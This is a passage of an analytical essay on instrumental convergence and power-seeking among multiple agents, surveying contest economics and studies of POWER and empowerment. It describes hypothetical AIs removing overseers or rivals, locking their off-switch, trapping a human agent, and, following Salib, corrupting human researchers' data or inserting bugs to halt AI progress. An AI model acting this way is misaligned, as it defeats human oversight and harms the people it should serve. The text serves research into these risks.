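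A threat gives an agent reason to remove the danger, which it can sometimes do without removing the rival. The paperclip machine that faced a one-in-ten risk of shutdown would give up as many as 124 expected paperclips to eliminate that risk. If a rival has access to the switch, disabling the rival for 100 paperclips would be worthwhile, but fitting a lock to the switch for 20 would be better. Both would stop the rival from switching the machine off, though the lock would leave the rival's other capabilities intact.

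Agents with opposite goals can want to remove the same threats. In *Toy model*, a short illustration of convergent goals, two overseers carry remote controls, one that can switch machines off and one that can change their goals. One machine wants as many boxes as possible on a marked square, and another has the opposite goal. Both would want to get rid of the overseers if the overseers could interfere with their plans. Even a machine whose only goal is to keep overseers safe would kill one if it expected the pair to take serious risks and could save the other that way.

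The case for preventing new rivals is more speculative, because the agent has to guess what they would want. But preventing them may take the least effort, since they cannot resist before they exist.

Agents can also weaken others without anyone intending it. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained simulated assistants to help a single user. The assistants often reduced a bystander's control over events, although nothing in their training referred to the bystander.

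### Contact and conflict

All four reasons require the agents to be able to affect one another. To show what happens without contact, Turner describes a universe in two halves. A person gives an AI its goal, after which the AI lives in the right half, the person lives in the left half, and nothing that happens in either can influence the other. Each of them values the history of the universe by adding together a value for the left and a value for the right. The AI's calculation is then

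EU(action) = EU of the right half, given the action + a constant

The constant stands for whatever happens on the left, which the AI's choices cannot change. The AI may still want enormous power over its own half, and it may do terrible things there if the person specified its goal badly. But it has no reason to seek power over the person. Turner notes an exception for agents that do not decide only by what their actions cause. Such an agent might commit to filling the right half with things the person hates unless the person runs the left half the way the agent wants.

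Nobody expects to live in such a universe, and Turner thinks that inferring danger from convergence is usually correct. The example shows only that the inference depends on an assumption about the agents' environment. It is fairly safe to assume that agents on Earth will come into contact, but how scarce resources are and how much an agent would lose by attacking vary much more.

Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture is that, when agents share a complicated world, goals out of line with ours tend to have optimal strategies that cause catastrophes for us, because those strategies involve seeking power. Something is a catastrophe for an agent if it destroys the agent's ability to get what it wants. An asteroid strike, for example, would be a catastrophe for many agents at once, however different their goals.

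Turner bases this on the claims that people will probably still be able to make the future go reasonably well if they keep control over it, and that other agents will realistically take that control away only to gain power for their own ends. The word "tend" allows for exceptions. A goal best served by doing nothing might be harmless even if it is quite unlike ours. An agent that valued human suffering for its own sake would be dangerous even without any instrumental reason to seek power.

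Turner imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for its own power. Having similar goals does not make them allies, just as it would not for two machines that each count only their own paperclips. Most things Ogre might want to do require resources that Giant will use to protect its own position, so each could gain power by deposing the other. Turner expects most agents to face a milder version of this competition, even if they want power only as a means to something else. Agents that start on opposite sides of the planet may take some time to get in each other's way.

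The conjecture is plausible for agents that give no weight to anyone else, but many other goals are also "out of line with ours". Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned but would have no obvious reason to take over the world. To have such a reason, it would need either to care far too little about human disempowerment or to value something else so highly that the amount it could realistically get would outweigh the harm. Thorstad accepts that training will produce some misaligned goals but doubts that anyone has shown it will produce goals this extreme. This doubt is reasonable, though weaker if a system could gain a great deal of power while doing only a little harm to each person.

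### Building up or cutting down

Even an agent that would benefit from a weaker rival may have a better use for its resources, namely improving itself. Suppose that two agents compete for a single prize, and that the first agent's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability:

P(first agent wins) = c₁/(c₁ + c₂)

Economists call a rule of this kind a contest success function, and this version is associated with Gordon Tullock's work on lobbying. If the agents have 6 units and 4 units, the stronger one wins with probability 0.6. Adding a unit of its own would raise this to 7/11, or about 0.64, while removing one from its rival would raise it to 6/9, or about 0.67. The weaker agent starts at 0.4 and would reach 5/11, or about 0.45, by adding a unit, and 4/9, or about 0.44, by removing one from its rival. If both options take the same effort, the stronger agent should therefore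 remove a unit from its rival, and the weaker one should add a unit of its own.

For small changes, the first agent's chance rises by c₂/(c₁ + c₂)² for each unit it adds and by c₁/(c₁ + c₂)² for each unit it removes from its rival. Its chance depends only on the ratio of the two capabilities, so a one-unit change matters more on the smaller side, where it is a larger fraction. If destroying a unit takes r times the resources of building one, attack is better only when c₁ is more than r times c₂. An agent three times as strong as its rival would therefore do better to attack as long as destroying a unit takes less than three times the resources of building one.

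This contest can give an agent a strong reason to want its rival weaker, but no reason to want less capability for everyone, because halving both agents' capability would not change the ratio.

Additional rivals make sabotage much less attractive. If the contestants have S units of capability in total, the first agent gains (S − c₁)/S² for each unit it adds to its own and c₁/S² for each unit it removes from any one rival. Attacking a single rival is therefore better only for an agent with more than half of the total. Among n equal contestants, a small improvement to oneself is worth n − 1 times as much as an equally small cut to one rival.

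If ten agents have 10 units each, each has a 10 per cent chance of winning. An agent that adds one unit raises its chance to 11/101, or about 10.9 per cent. If it instead removes one unit from a rival, its chance rises only to 10/99, or about 10.1 per cent. The other eight rivals gain just as much without any effort. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon because of this benefit to others.

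The protection disappears if one attack can hit every rival at once. An agent that removed one unit from each of its nine rivals would have a 10/91 chance of winning, or about 11.0 per cent, slightly more than if it added a unit to itself. An agent that controlled the only wire supplier could therefore be more dangerous to the other contestants than one that could break a single competitor's press.

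### Sabotage among people and firms

Economists have studied this choice mostly in workplaces and markets. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a contestant's expected payoff as

loser's prize + P(winning) × (winner's prize − loser's prize) − cost of effort and sabotage

A contestant can raise the chance of winning by performing better or by making others perform worse. A larger gap between the prizes makes both more rewarding. Edward Lazear's 1989 work on wages was among the first to include sabotage, which he defined as costly action by one worker that harms another's output. In later models by Konrad and by Chen, contestants also have an incentive to sabotage one another.

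Sabotage is rarely recorded, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments and sport. Chowdhury and Gürtler also cite a survey of Australian employees, who helped one another less when their pay depended on relative performance. Withholding help is a mild form of sabotage, but the result fits the theory. Chowdhury and Gürtler distinguish sabotage from nastiness, as when people in experiments destroy others' money without gaining anything themselves. For a nasty person, harm is a final goal, whereas a saboteur harms rivals to win and would stop if there were no prize.

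Chowdhury and Gürtler note that most sabotage targets the most able contestant. The formula c₁/S does not predict this, because removing a unit has the same effect whichever rival loses it. Targeting the most able makes more sense in a contest that the best performer wins outright, where sabotaging someone far behind achieves nothing. *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, by Liu, Lu and colleagues, shows that even with two players, the more productive one does not always suffer more attacks, and that sabotage can be greater when the two are close in productivity. How strong a rival must be to attract sabotage therefore depends on how capability affects the chance of winning the contest.

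Sabotage may also have effects that no contestant wants. People put less effort into their work when they expect others to undo it, and Chowdhury and Gürtler note that in extreme cases the best candidates may stay away altogether. Contestants who each want more capability for themselves could therefore leave the world with less capability in total.

Firms can harm competitors without touching their property by raising their costs, a strategy the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described in 1983. Suppose a firm makes a box of staples for $6, while its competitors' costs of $10 set the market price. A new regulation adds $1 per box to the firm's costs and $3 to everyone else's, so the price rises to $13. If customers buy as many boxes as before, the firm's profit on each box rises from $4 to $6. The firm therefore has reason to lobby for the regulation, even though it makes the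 whole industry, including the firm itself, less efficient.

The firm in this example would gain even if the rule raised all costs by the same 30 per cent. Its own cost would rise to $7.80 and its profit to $5.20 a box. An agent can therefore prefer that it and its competitors lose productive capability in the same proportion, but only under narrow conditions. The firm's gain comes from customers paying a higher price, and the firm would be worse off if that price reduced sales by more than about 23 per cent. Its competitors gain nothing because they sell at cost both before and after the change.

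### Reasons to keep a rival capable

In the contest formula, the prize stays the same size however capable the contestants are. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention a model by Beviá and Corchón in which the contestants instead share what they jointly produce, so a saboteur gets a larger share of a smaller total.

Whether an agent gains by weakening a rival depends on how fast the prize shrinks as their combined capability falls. In the earlier example, the agents have 6 and 4 units of capability, and suppose each receives a share of the prize in proportion to its capability. If the prize is fixed at 100, removing a unit from the weaker agent raises the stronger one's payoff from 60 to about 67. If the prize is 10 for every unit the two have between them, the stronger agent gets 60 either way. If the prize is the square of their combined capability, because they achieve more together than apart,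 the stronger agent's payoff falls from 60 to 54. An agent therefore has reason to protect a rival's capability when the prize grows more than in proportion to their combined capability, even if it cares nothing for the rival.

Specialization is one source of such gains. Suppose each maker needs one spool of wire and one charged battery for every box it produces. The paperclip maker can make either in an hour. The staple maker needs two hours for a spool and six for a battery. Working alone for 24 hours, the paperclip maker makes enough materials for 12 boxes and the staple maker enough for 3. If the staple maker instead makes only spools and trades 8 of them for 4 of the paperclip maker's batteries, it ends the day with materials for 4 boxes. The paperclip maker, having made 18 batteries and 6 spools, has enough for 14 after the trade.

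The paperclip maker is faster at both jobs, but it still produces more by trading with the staple maker than it would alone. It would produce even more if it could seize the staple maker's equipment and keep all 12 spools, which would let it make 18 boxes. Trade therefore gives it a reason not to destroy the staple maker, but protects the staple maker from conquest only if the effort of conquest would reduce the paperclip maker's output by more than 4 boxes a day.

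Trade also changes the balance of power between the two. If they later fought over a fixed prize, and fighting strength were proportional to output, the paperclip maker's chance of winning would be 12/15, or 80 per cent, without trade and 14/18, or about 78 per cent, with it. A paperclip maker that cared only about winning that fight would refuse to trade, even though trade would make it richer.

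A rival can also be useful as an ally against a third party, but this gives an agent reason to keep the rival strong only if it can rely on the rival afterwards. Suppose that two agents with 10 units each join forces against a third with 20. Under the contest formula, they win half the time. If one of them had already sabotaged its ally, cutting it to 5 units, they would win only about 43 per cent of the time (15/35). If the allies share the prize equally, the cut lowers the saboteur's expected share from 25 per cent to about 21 per cent. If they instead fight each other for the whole prize under the same formula, the cut raises the saboteur's overall chance of winning it from 25 per cent (10/40) to about 29 per cent (10/35).

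### Would an AI want a more capable successor?

An AI that can build better AIs might create its own strongest rival. Omohundro and Bostrom both list self-improvement as a convergent goal. But in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI would usually avoid it if it couldn't control its successor's goals. People fear machines more capable than themselves because those machines might have different goals, and Salib thinks an AI would have the same reason to fear an improved version of itself.

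Giving the successor a goal with the same wording may not help, because a successor that counted only its own paperclips would compete with its predecessor for the metal. Salib expects such self-referring goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does rather than for what happens in the world as a whole.

An identical reward function may not help either, because a trained system's goal can differ from its reward function. An AI rewarded for making paperclips by bending metal might come to value bending metal, while a successor trained on the same rewards might discover casting and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would see it as wasting metal. The first AI could not simply copy its real goals into the successor, because they would be spread across billions of parameters, which it might be no better than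 people at interpreting.

Salib applies the argument both to an AI that modifies itself and to one that builds a separate machine, because the concern in each case is whether the result would still serve the AI's present goals. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the human example of a brain implant that raises IQ, which few people would accept if they knew it would make them want to kill their loved ones.

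Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk, and making sure a successor shares its goals (alignment). An AI that could align successors from the start could improve itself without pausing. Salib thinks recognizing the risk will much more likely come first and alignment last, because most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. If alignment turned out to be the easy part, people would probably have solved it too. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

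AIs that wanted a pause might also try to impose it on others. They could make agreements by showing one another their code, then corrupt human researchers' data or insert bugs into the researchers' programs. Salib presents this as a way AIs might save people from building a superintelligence. It is also an example of agents preventing new rivals, and people might not welcome the methods.

The argument is sound for an AI that is already doing well and knows little about its successor. Suppose an AI expects 1,000 paperclips if it stays as it is, 5,000 if it builds a successor that shares its goal, and none if it builds one that does not. It should build only if the probability of a shared goal is above 1/5. But an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon has much less to lose. If staying as it is would bring only 100 paperclips, the threshold falls to 1/50. Salib mentions that developers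 tend to stop running old models and treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it is equally a reason for them to risk building a successor.

An AI could also improve itself in many ways that carry little risk to its goals, such as buying faster processors, collecting better data or running temporary copies of itself. Salib replies that a large increase in speed might change an AI's priorities, that copies with self-referring goals would compete, and that people might notice an AI building a chip factory. These are reasons for an AI to be careful, but they hardly show that it would turn down every safe upgrade, and a series of safe upgrades might make it much more capable.

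The restraint would also be weakest in AIs with simple goals about the world, where people might most want it. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible, whoever made them, might find it easier to check that a successor shared its goal, and it would not object to being the less capable of the two. Salib accepts that an AI might gladly give way to a successor perfectly aligned with its priorities.

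Salib's AI is broadly consistent with instrumental convergence. It would welcome any capability it could be sure of using for its present goals, but it refuses a successor because the extra capability might belong to a rival. Its refusal would not necessarily stop progress, because capability can keep rising as long as people decide which models to train.

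## What do models with several agents show?

An agent's POWER, or how well it could do on average across many possible goals, also depends on what other agents do. Researchers have extended the measure to one-round games and to pairs of agents moving around a grid. Others use a related measure called empowerment, which doesn't depend on goals.

### POWER in a constant-sum game

Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, study games in which all players choose their actions at once. Chance gives each player a type, which determines its goal. A player knows its own type but has only probabilities for the others', and its strategy specifies what it will do for each type it might have. To find one player's POWER, they hold the other players' strategies fixed and ask how much the player could expect if it always made its best reply:

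POWER(i) = average over i's types of [highest expected reward that any action would give i, given the others' strategies]

The player need not actually make that reply. POWER counts what it could get, not what it gets.

They proved that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to some constant c, the players' POWERs add up to at least c. The POWERs add up to exactly c if and only if the players are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

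The proof is short. A player's best action earns at least as much as the average of the actions it really takes, so

POWER(i) ≥ expected reward(i)

for every player. Adding these up gives the sum of the POWERs on the left and c on the right. The two sides are equal only if every player is already making its best reply, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Whenever the sum is greater than c, the difference is the total that the players are missing by not making their best replies.

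Matching pennies is an example of the theorem. Two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ, so c is 0. Suppose both players always show heads. The matcher wins 1 and can't do better, so its POWER is 1. The other player loses 1 but could win 1 by switching to tails, so its POWER is also 1. The POWERs add up to 2, although the rewards add up to 0.

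If both players instead toss their coins, neither can do better than break even on average, whichever side it shows, so each has a POWER of 0. Both tossing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and the sum of the players' POWER there falls to the constant, 0. In an intermediate case, where both players show heads three times in four, each has a POWER of 1/2 and the sum is 1.

If the matcher shows heads with probability p and the other player does so with probability q, the matcher's POWER is |2q − 1| and the other player's is |2p − 1|. Each player's POWER therefore depends only on how predictable its opponent is. A player that becomes less predictable gains no POWER, but it reduces its opponent's by leaving less of a pattern to exploit.

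### Why the sum falls as players improve

Stavrianos and Turner conclude that the players' combined POWER tends to fall as their strategies improve, but some improvements leave it unchanged. If the losing player in the all-heads game switches to tails, it starts to win every round, but the sum stays at 2 because the matcher could now win by switching to tails too. The sum falls when players become harder to exploit, and a player can do better against a particular opponent without becoming harder to exploit.

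Turner at first expected the sum to stay constant. He had also considered defining power as what a player could guarantee against everyone else's best efforts. On that definition, the sum in matching pennies would always be 0, because a player who tosses its coin breaks even on average against any opponent, and neither player can guarantee more. The sum is not always 0 under the published definition, which counts what each player can gain from the other's mistakes.

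In a comment on the post, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that this makes the total highest when everybody plays badly, although bad play does not make the players of a constant-sum game better off as a group. He suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner replied that the fall reflects something real, since better players leave fewer openings. Turner is right about that, but the sum still doesn't measure total capability, for the reason Kokotajlo gave. In a chess game between two beginners, a flawless player could win from either side, so if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, each beginner has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2. Between two flawless players the sum would be 0, although both are far more capable than the beginners.

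The theorem also doesn't imply that players would want the sum to fall. When both players in matching pennies switch from showing heads to tossing their coins, the matcher's average reward drops from 1 to 0 and its opponent's rises from −1 to 0. The opponent would welcome this change, but the matcher would resist it.

Stavrianos and Turner suggest a broader principle, which they call power-scarcity, that one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense in games with several agents. This follows from the theorem for constant-sum games between flawless players, because a position that gives one side more must give the other side less. For other games it is a conjecture. One commenter doubted that it would hold in ordinary life, where a new idea can give everybody more options.

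They also suspect that players with identical rewards would each have as much POWER as possible, but such players can have much less if they fail to coordinate. Suppose two players each win 1 if their coins match and nothing if they differ. If each expects the other to toss its coin, neither gains by choosing a side instead, so tossing is a Nash equilibrium. Each then has a POWER of only 1/2, when both could have had 1 by agreeing on heads.

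### Two agents on a grid

The theorem covers a single round, and a game can have several Nash equilibria that may give a player different amounts of POWER. *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (Harris and Suo, 2022) and the experiments leading up to it avoid this problem by letting two agents learn one after the other.

An agent that represents a human learns first. For each of many randomly drawn goals, it learns the best policy in a world where the other agent moves at random. The experimenters then freeze these policies. A second agent, which represents a powerful AI, learns the best reply to each frozen policy for each of its own goals. This order reflects an assumption that such an AI would learn so much faster than people that they would hardly seem to change from its point of view.

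Harris and Suo then calculate both agents' POWER in every joint state (every combination of the two agents' positions) by letting both follow their policies and averaging the future rewards over many pairs of goals. The human agent's POWER therefore measures what its outdated policies achieve in the AI's presence, not what it could achieve if it responded better to the AI. Turner's warning about confusing reward with a trained system's goal does not apply to these agents, because they follow calculated policies that maximize their rewards.

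In the smallest experiment, two agents share a 3×3 grid. They can occupy the same cell, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. At each step, each agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring cell, so it has the most moves at the centre and the fewest in the corners. The experimenters use a correlation coefficient to compare the agents' POWERs across the joint states. The coefficient is 1 if one agent's POWER rises linearly with the other's, −1 if it falls linearly as the other's rises, and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

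When the agents have identical goals, the correlation is necessarily 1, because both always receive the same rewards. The human agent has slightly more POWER when the AI is in the centre and the human is in a corner (0.9206) than when their positions are reversed (0.9139). The AI is better at pursuing their common goal, so its freedom of movement is worth more to both agents than the human's.

When the goals are independent, the correlation is about −0.5. The human agent has the most POWER when it is in the centre and the AI is in a corner, and has less where the AI has more options. Agents tend to value joint states in opposite ways even when their final goals are unrelated, which Harris and Suo call instrumental misalignment by default.

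The experimenters also tried goals between these two extremes by giving the AI the human agent's goal with some probability and otherwise drawing its goal independently. The correlation between the goals equals that probability, and it had to reach about 0.2 before the correlation between the agents' POWERs rose to zero.

### A maze, and a rule against sharing a cell

The next experiments used a maze of 31 cells and agents with independent goals. At first, the agents could pass through each other, so there were 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. In one cell, the human agent had a POWER of 0.680 when the AI was beside it in a corridor, and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction and could move in more directions.

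Harris and Suo then forbade the agents to occupy the same cell, which left 31 × 30 = 930 joint states and let each agent block the other. This reversed the comparison. The human agent's POWER was 0.640 with the AI beside it in the corridor, where it could no longer walk past, and 0.651 with the AI at the junction.

The rule's effect on the correlation between the agents' POWERs depended on how far ahead the agents planned, which is set by the discount factor γ. When γ is 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for a hundredth of an immediate one, and when γ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for more than a third.

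| Planning horizon | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule made short-sighted agents slightly less misaligned. They share an interest in keeping apart, because each loses POWER when the other stands next to it and blocks one of its few immediate moves.

For far-sighted agents, the rule made matters worse because the maze had a dead-end corridor in its upper right, where the AI could trap the human agent by standing at the exit. The human agent's POWER was much lower in the two cells where it could be trapped. The AI's POWER was highest when the human agent stood in one of those cells and the AI was two steps from being able to block the exit. This advantage appeared rather suddenly as γ rose above about 0.9.

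Under the rule, the correlation was the same for both planning horizons, and without the rule the far-sighted pair was less misaligned, so the results don't support the claim that far-sighted agents are generally more hostile. The corridor result shows that agents that plan further ahead can find an advantage in trapping a rival, if their surroundings offer one.

### What the AI wanted, and what the human agent wanted

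A negative correlation seems to imply that each agent would like the other to have fewer options. In most of these experiments, only the human agent had such a preference. The AI's POWER barely changed with the human agent's position, both on the small grid and in the maze without the blocking rule. A made-up example shows how the correlation can still be strongly negative:

| Human agent's position | AI's position | Human agent's POWER | AI's POWER |
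|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Corner | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Centre | Centre | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Corner | Corner | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Corner | Centre | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The human agent loses 0.05 whenever the AI moves to the centre, while the AI loses nothing wherever the human agent goes. The correlation between the last two columns is about −0.45. An agent in the AI's place would want the centre for itself but would not try to keep the human agent out. Only the corridor gave the AI a clear reason to want the human agent to have less.

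The AI's indifference probably comes from the order in which the agents learned. The human agent learned first, while the AI moved at random, and it could not change its policy once the AI stopped doing so. Harris and Suo think that the AI was able to exploit these fixed policies almost perfectly from any position. A rival that can't adapt is hardly a threat, so there is little reason to weaken it. The fixed policies probably also exaggerate the human agent's losses, since an agent that could keep learning might stay out of the dead end. In early tests, the results also changed noticeably when the AI followed a fixed routine, instead of moving at random, while the human agent was learning. The set-up represents an AI that is already dominant, so we can learn little from it about two agents of similar ability.

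### Goals about where the other agent stands

The small grid has no obstacles or scarce supplies, and the agents can walk through each other. They still conflict because each agent receives a separate random reward for every joint state (the positions of both agents), not for every cell. Every time the AI moves, all the rewards around the human agent change. For example, the human agent might get its best reward when it is in the top left and the AI is in the bottom right. It can walk to its own cell, but it can't make the AI go to the other one.

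If each agent had cared only about its own position, its POWER would have depended only on where it stood, and the correlation between the human agent's POWER and the AI's over the 81 joint states would have been exactly zero. The negative correlations for agents that can pass through each other therefore result from goals that concern the other agent's position. The joint state is like a scarce resource, because there is only one at a time and both agents want to choose it, so their goals compete even though they originated independently.

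The assumption is extreme, because it makes each agent care about every detail of the other's situation, while most people don't care which side of the street a stranger walks on. It is not absurd, though, since many people care about the state of their town or the climate, which others also affect. In Turner's universe of two halves, neither agent could affect the other. In these experiments the agents do affect each other, mainly because the experimenters gave them goals that guarantee it.

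Something similar may explain the AI's interest in the corridor. An AI rewarded for a joint state gains by holding the human agent in a convenient place. If the AI cared only about its own position, its main reason to trap the human agent would be to keep that agent out of the way.

### Independent goals are not opposed goals

Harris and Suo varied the correlation between the goals from 0 to 1 and never made it negative, so their results do not cover opposed goals. For one kind of opposition, one can work out the answer without an experiment. Suppose that in every joint state the AI's reward is 1 minus the human agent's reward. The rewards then add up to 1 at every step. Since the experimenters evaluate both agents while they follow the same pair of policies, the POWERs would add up to 1 in every joint state too:

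POWER(AI) = 1 − POWER(human agent)

The correlation would be −1 in any maze and for any planning horizon. The AI would no longer be indifferent, because any position that was bad for the human agent would be just as good for the AI. (In matching pennies the POWERs could add up to more than the constant, because the definition credited each player with a best reply that it might not make. Here both agents get only what their policies achieve.)

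This extreme case is easy because the agents have no common interests. Testing goals that are opposed on only some outcomes would need new experiments. Gladstone AI, the company where Harris and Suo did this work, released its software as POWERplay in 2022, so others can run those experiments.

The figure of 0.2 means that the AI has exactly the human agent's goal in one case out of five and an unrelated goal in the other four, not that every AI is one-fifth aligned. The POWER of a state is the average over these cases, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who met an unrelated AI would be no safer because a perfectly aligned one had been possible. Mixing the goals in another way, for example by giving every AI a blend of the human agent's rewards and its own, could move the threshold. Harris and Suo point out that their curve depends strongly on the method of mixing.

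They also warn that a disaster can occur despite a high correlation. Two agents may agree about nearly every state and still disagree about the one the AI likes best. A capable AI will try to reach that state, and its average agreement with the human agent will help the human little.

The experiments therefore illustrate what can happen. Harris and Suo describe them similarly, as existence proofs chosen from hundreds of runs. Independent goals can be enough to make one agent worse off when another has more options. Whether this usually happens depends on how much the agents' goals concern the same things, which the experimenters fixed in advance.

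### Empowerment when every agent looks after itself

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions affect what it will later observe. Formally, it is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent's choice of actions could carry about its future state. An agent with four actions that reliably lead to four different states has an empowerment of 2 bits. If all four actions lead to the same state, or if the outcome is random whatever the agent does, its empowerment is 0. The calculation doesn't use goals, so there is no need to decide which goals to average over. However, it also counts a trivial difference between outcomes as much as an important one.

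Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state. The other agents' actions act as interference, as when several people talk in the same room. In the simplest case, where each agent controls a single quantity, their formula reduces to

empowerment = ½ log₂(1 + own strength / (noise + interference))

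Suppose that the noise is 1, that two agents each have a strength of 3, and that all of the rival's strength reaches the first agent as interference. The first agent's empowerment is then ½ log₂(1 + 3/4), or about 0.40 bits. Changing the agents' strengths gives the following results:

| Change | First agent's empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Halve its own strength | 0.23 |
| Halve the rival's strength | 0.57 |
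| Halve both | 0.34 |

An agent that wanted as much empowerment as possible would therefore want more strength for itself and less for its rival, but it would not want both to lose half their strength. The background noise stays the same when both agents weaken, so it obscures more of what each one does. With almost no noise, only the ratio of their strengths would matter, as in the contest formula, and the agent would be indifferent to a cut that weakened both by the same proportion.

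Shah and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent could twist its own hinge and tried to maximize its empowerment over its own angle. When one agent was much stronger, it usually swung upright and stayed there, while the tendon held the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could end up upright, each with fairly high empowerment, though generally less than a dominant agent with a weak partner.

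The strong agent dominated the other as a by-product of pursuing its own interests with a large advantage in strength, not because it aimed to hold the other down. It did not plan for a reaction, because each agent chose its next action as if the other would do nothing. An agent that could choose its partner's strength might still prefer a weak partner, since the strong agent gained more empowerment from domination than from sharing.

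The results changed when the researchers instructed one agent to maximize the other's empowerment. The assisted agent then reached the upright position in many cases where it had been too weak to do so alone, and a stronger helper made this possible in more cases. Whether a stronger neighbour helped or hindered an agent therefore depended on the neighbour's goal.

A larger simulation had 125 agents moving in a flock, where each tends to turn towards its neighbours' heading. With no other motive, they all end up going the same way, and individual agents lose control over their direction. When every agent tried to preserve its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams going in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. The upright position is scarce for a weak pendulum with a strong partner, but nothing in the flock is scarce in that way, since one agent can turn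 left without preventing another from turning right.

### Helping one agent at another's expense

Yang and colleagues found that assistants trained to help one user often did so at a bystander's expense. They trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. To measure how often bystanders were harmed, they generated 400 layouts of walls and boxes on a 5×5 grid and compared each trained assistant with one that acted at random. They counted a bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower with the trained assistant.

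| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered: maximizing the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered: pursuing the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not always do more harm. An assistant that could move any box had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way, which may be why the rate fell to 31 per cent. Being able to freeze the bystander made a large difference only for the assistants that pursued an inferred goal. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as a disturbance and removed it. The others already expected the bystander to move randomly and had less to gain by stopping it.

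Some of the harm came from the assistant's inaction. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The assistant could have moved the box but left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

The researchers also prove a theorem about when this kind of harm must occur. Suppose that an assistant chooses actions that help the user and harm the bystander by at least δ each, and that it does so more often than the random assistant by a total of η. If the bystander gains at most ε from everything else, it must end up worse off whenever ηδ is greater than ε. The theorem does little more than compare the bystander's losses with its gains, but it is useful because it directs attention to how often an assistant takes such actions rather than whether it has the opportunity.

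The simulations have some of the same weaknesses as the grid experiments with POWER. The bystander follows a fixed pathfinding method and never learns to avoid the assistant, and the measure covers only the next three steps. But unlike the agents of Harris and Suo, the user and the bystander aim only to reach their own goal cells. The conflict comes from boxes and narrow passages, so it can't be an artefact of goals about other agents' positions.

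One remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts. An ordinary assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but it also made the user reach its goals less often.

A plain sum also doesn't depend on how evenly people share power. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI whose goal is to give people power, and they add up that power differently. They first estimate roughly how many different goals a person could achieve, with a penalty for uncertain success. With their preferred penalty, a free choice between two certain outcomes counts as two goals, while a choice between two coin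 tosses, with four possible outcomes between them, counts as one.

In the simplest version of their formula, the AI then tries to minimize the sum, over all people, of 1/(number of goals the person can achieve). If two people can achieve 4 goals each, the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. If one can achieve 15 and the other only 1, it is 1/15 + 1, or about 1.07, which is worse even though the total number of goals has doubled. Whether a change increases "total power" can therefore depend on how one adds up different people's power, and one can't determine the right way by measurement.

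### Limiting a partner, and harming an opponent

Agents may have reason to limit each other's power even when they expect to cooperate. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define a partner's power over an agent as the largest loss the partner could cause it by acting against it for a single step. Suppose two agents can each choose a risky action, which earns 3 if the other cooperates but 0 if the other attacks, or a safe action, which earns 2 either way. An agent that takes the risky action gives its partner a power of 3 over it, while the safe action gives the partner none.

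If the partner will attack with probability λ, the risky action is worth 3 − 3λ, so the agent should play safe if λ is greater than 1/3. This holds whether the attack would come from malice, a fault or a change of goals. If the partner would have cooperated, the agent gets 1 less by playing safe, so mistrust alone can make an agent accept less for itself. However, like the lock on the paperclip machine's switch, playing safe doesn't change the other agent's abilities.

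At the other extreme, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, built a computer-game character with the goal of weakening its opponent. It chooses actions that raise its own empowerment and lower the human player's, weighting the two equally, with a small bonus for staying able to affect what the player perceives. Because the designers wrote hostility into its objective, the character can't show whether other goals would lead to hostility, but it does show how an agent's concern for its own empowerment changes the way it treats an opponent.

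When the weights were equal and the character had a ranged weapon, it stayed in its own part of the level and shot the player only if the player came in. Attacking would have reduced its own empowerment, because it would have had to pass through narrow gaps where it had few options. When the designers put most of the weight on the player's loss, the character left its safe position and hunted the player down.

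In another level, the character and the player stood on a platform surrounded by lava. The character pushed the player in and blocked the way back. When the designers gave the character the ability to heal, it still pushed the player in, but then healed the player just enough to prevent death but not escape. Keeping the player alive and under its control added to the character's own empowerment, while the player's empowerment remained low. With less weight on its own empowerment, the character let the player die.

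## Can two opposed agents both prefer a world with less capability?

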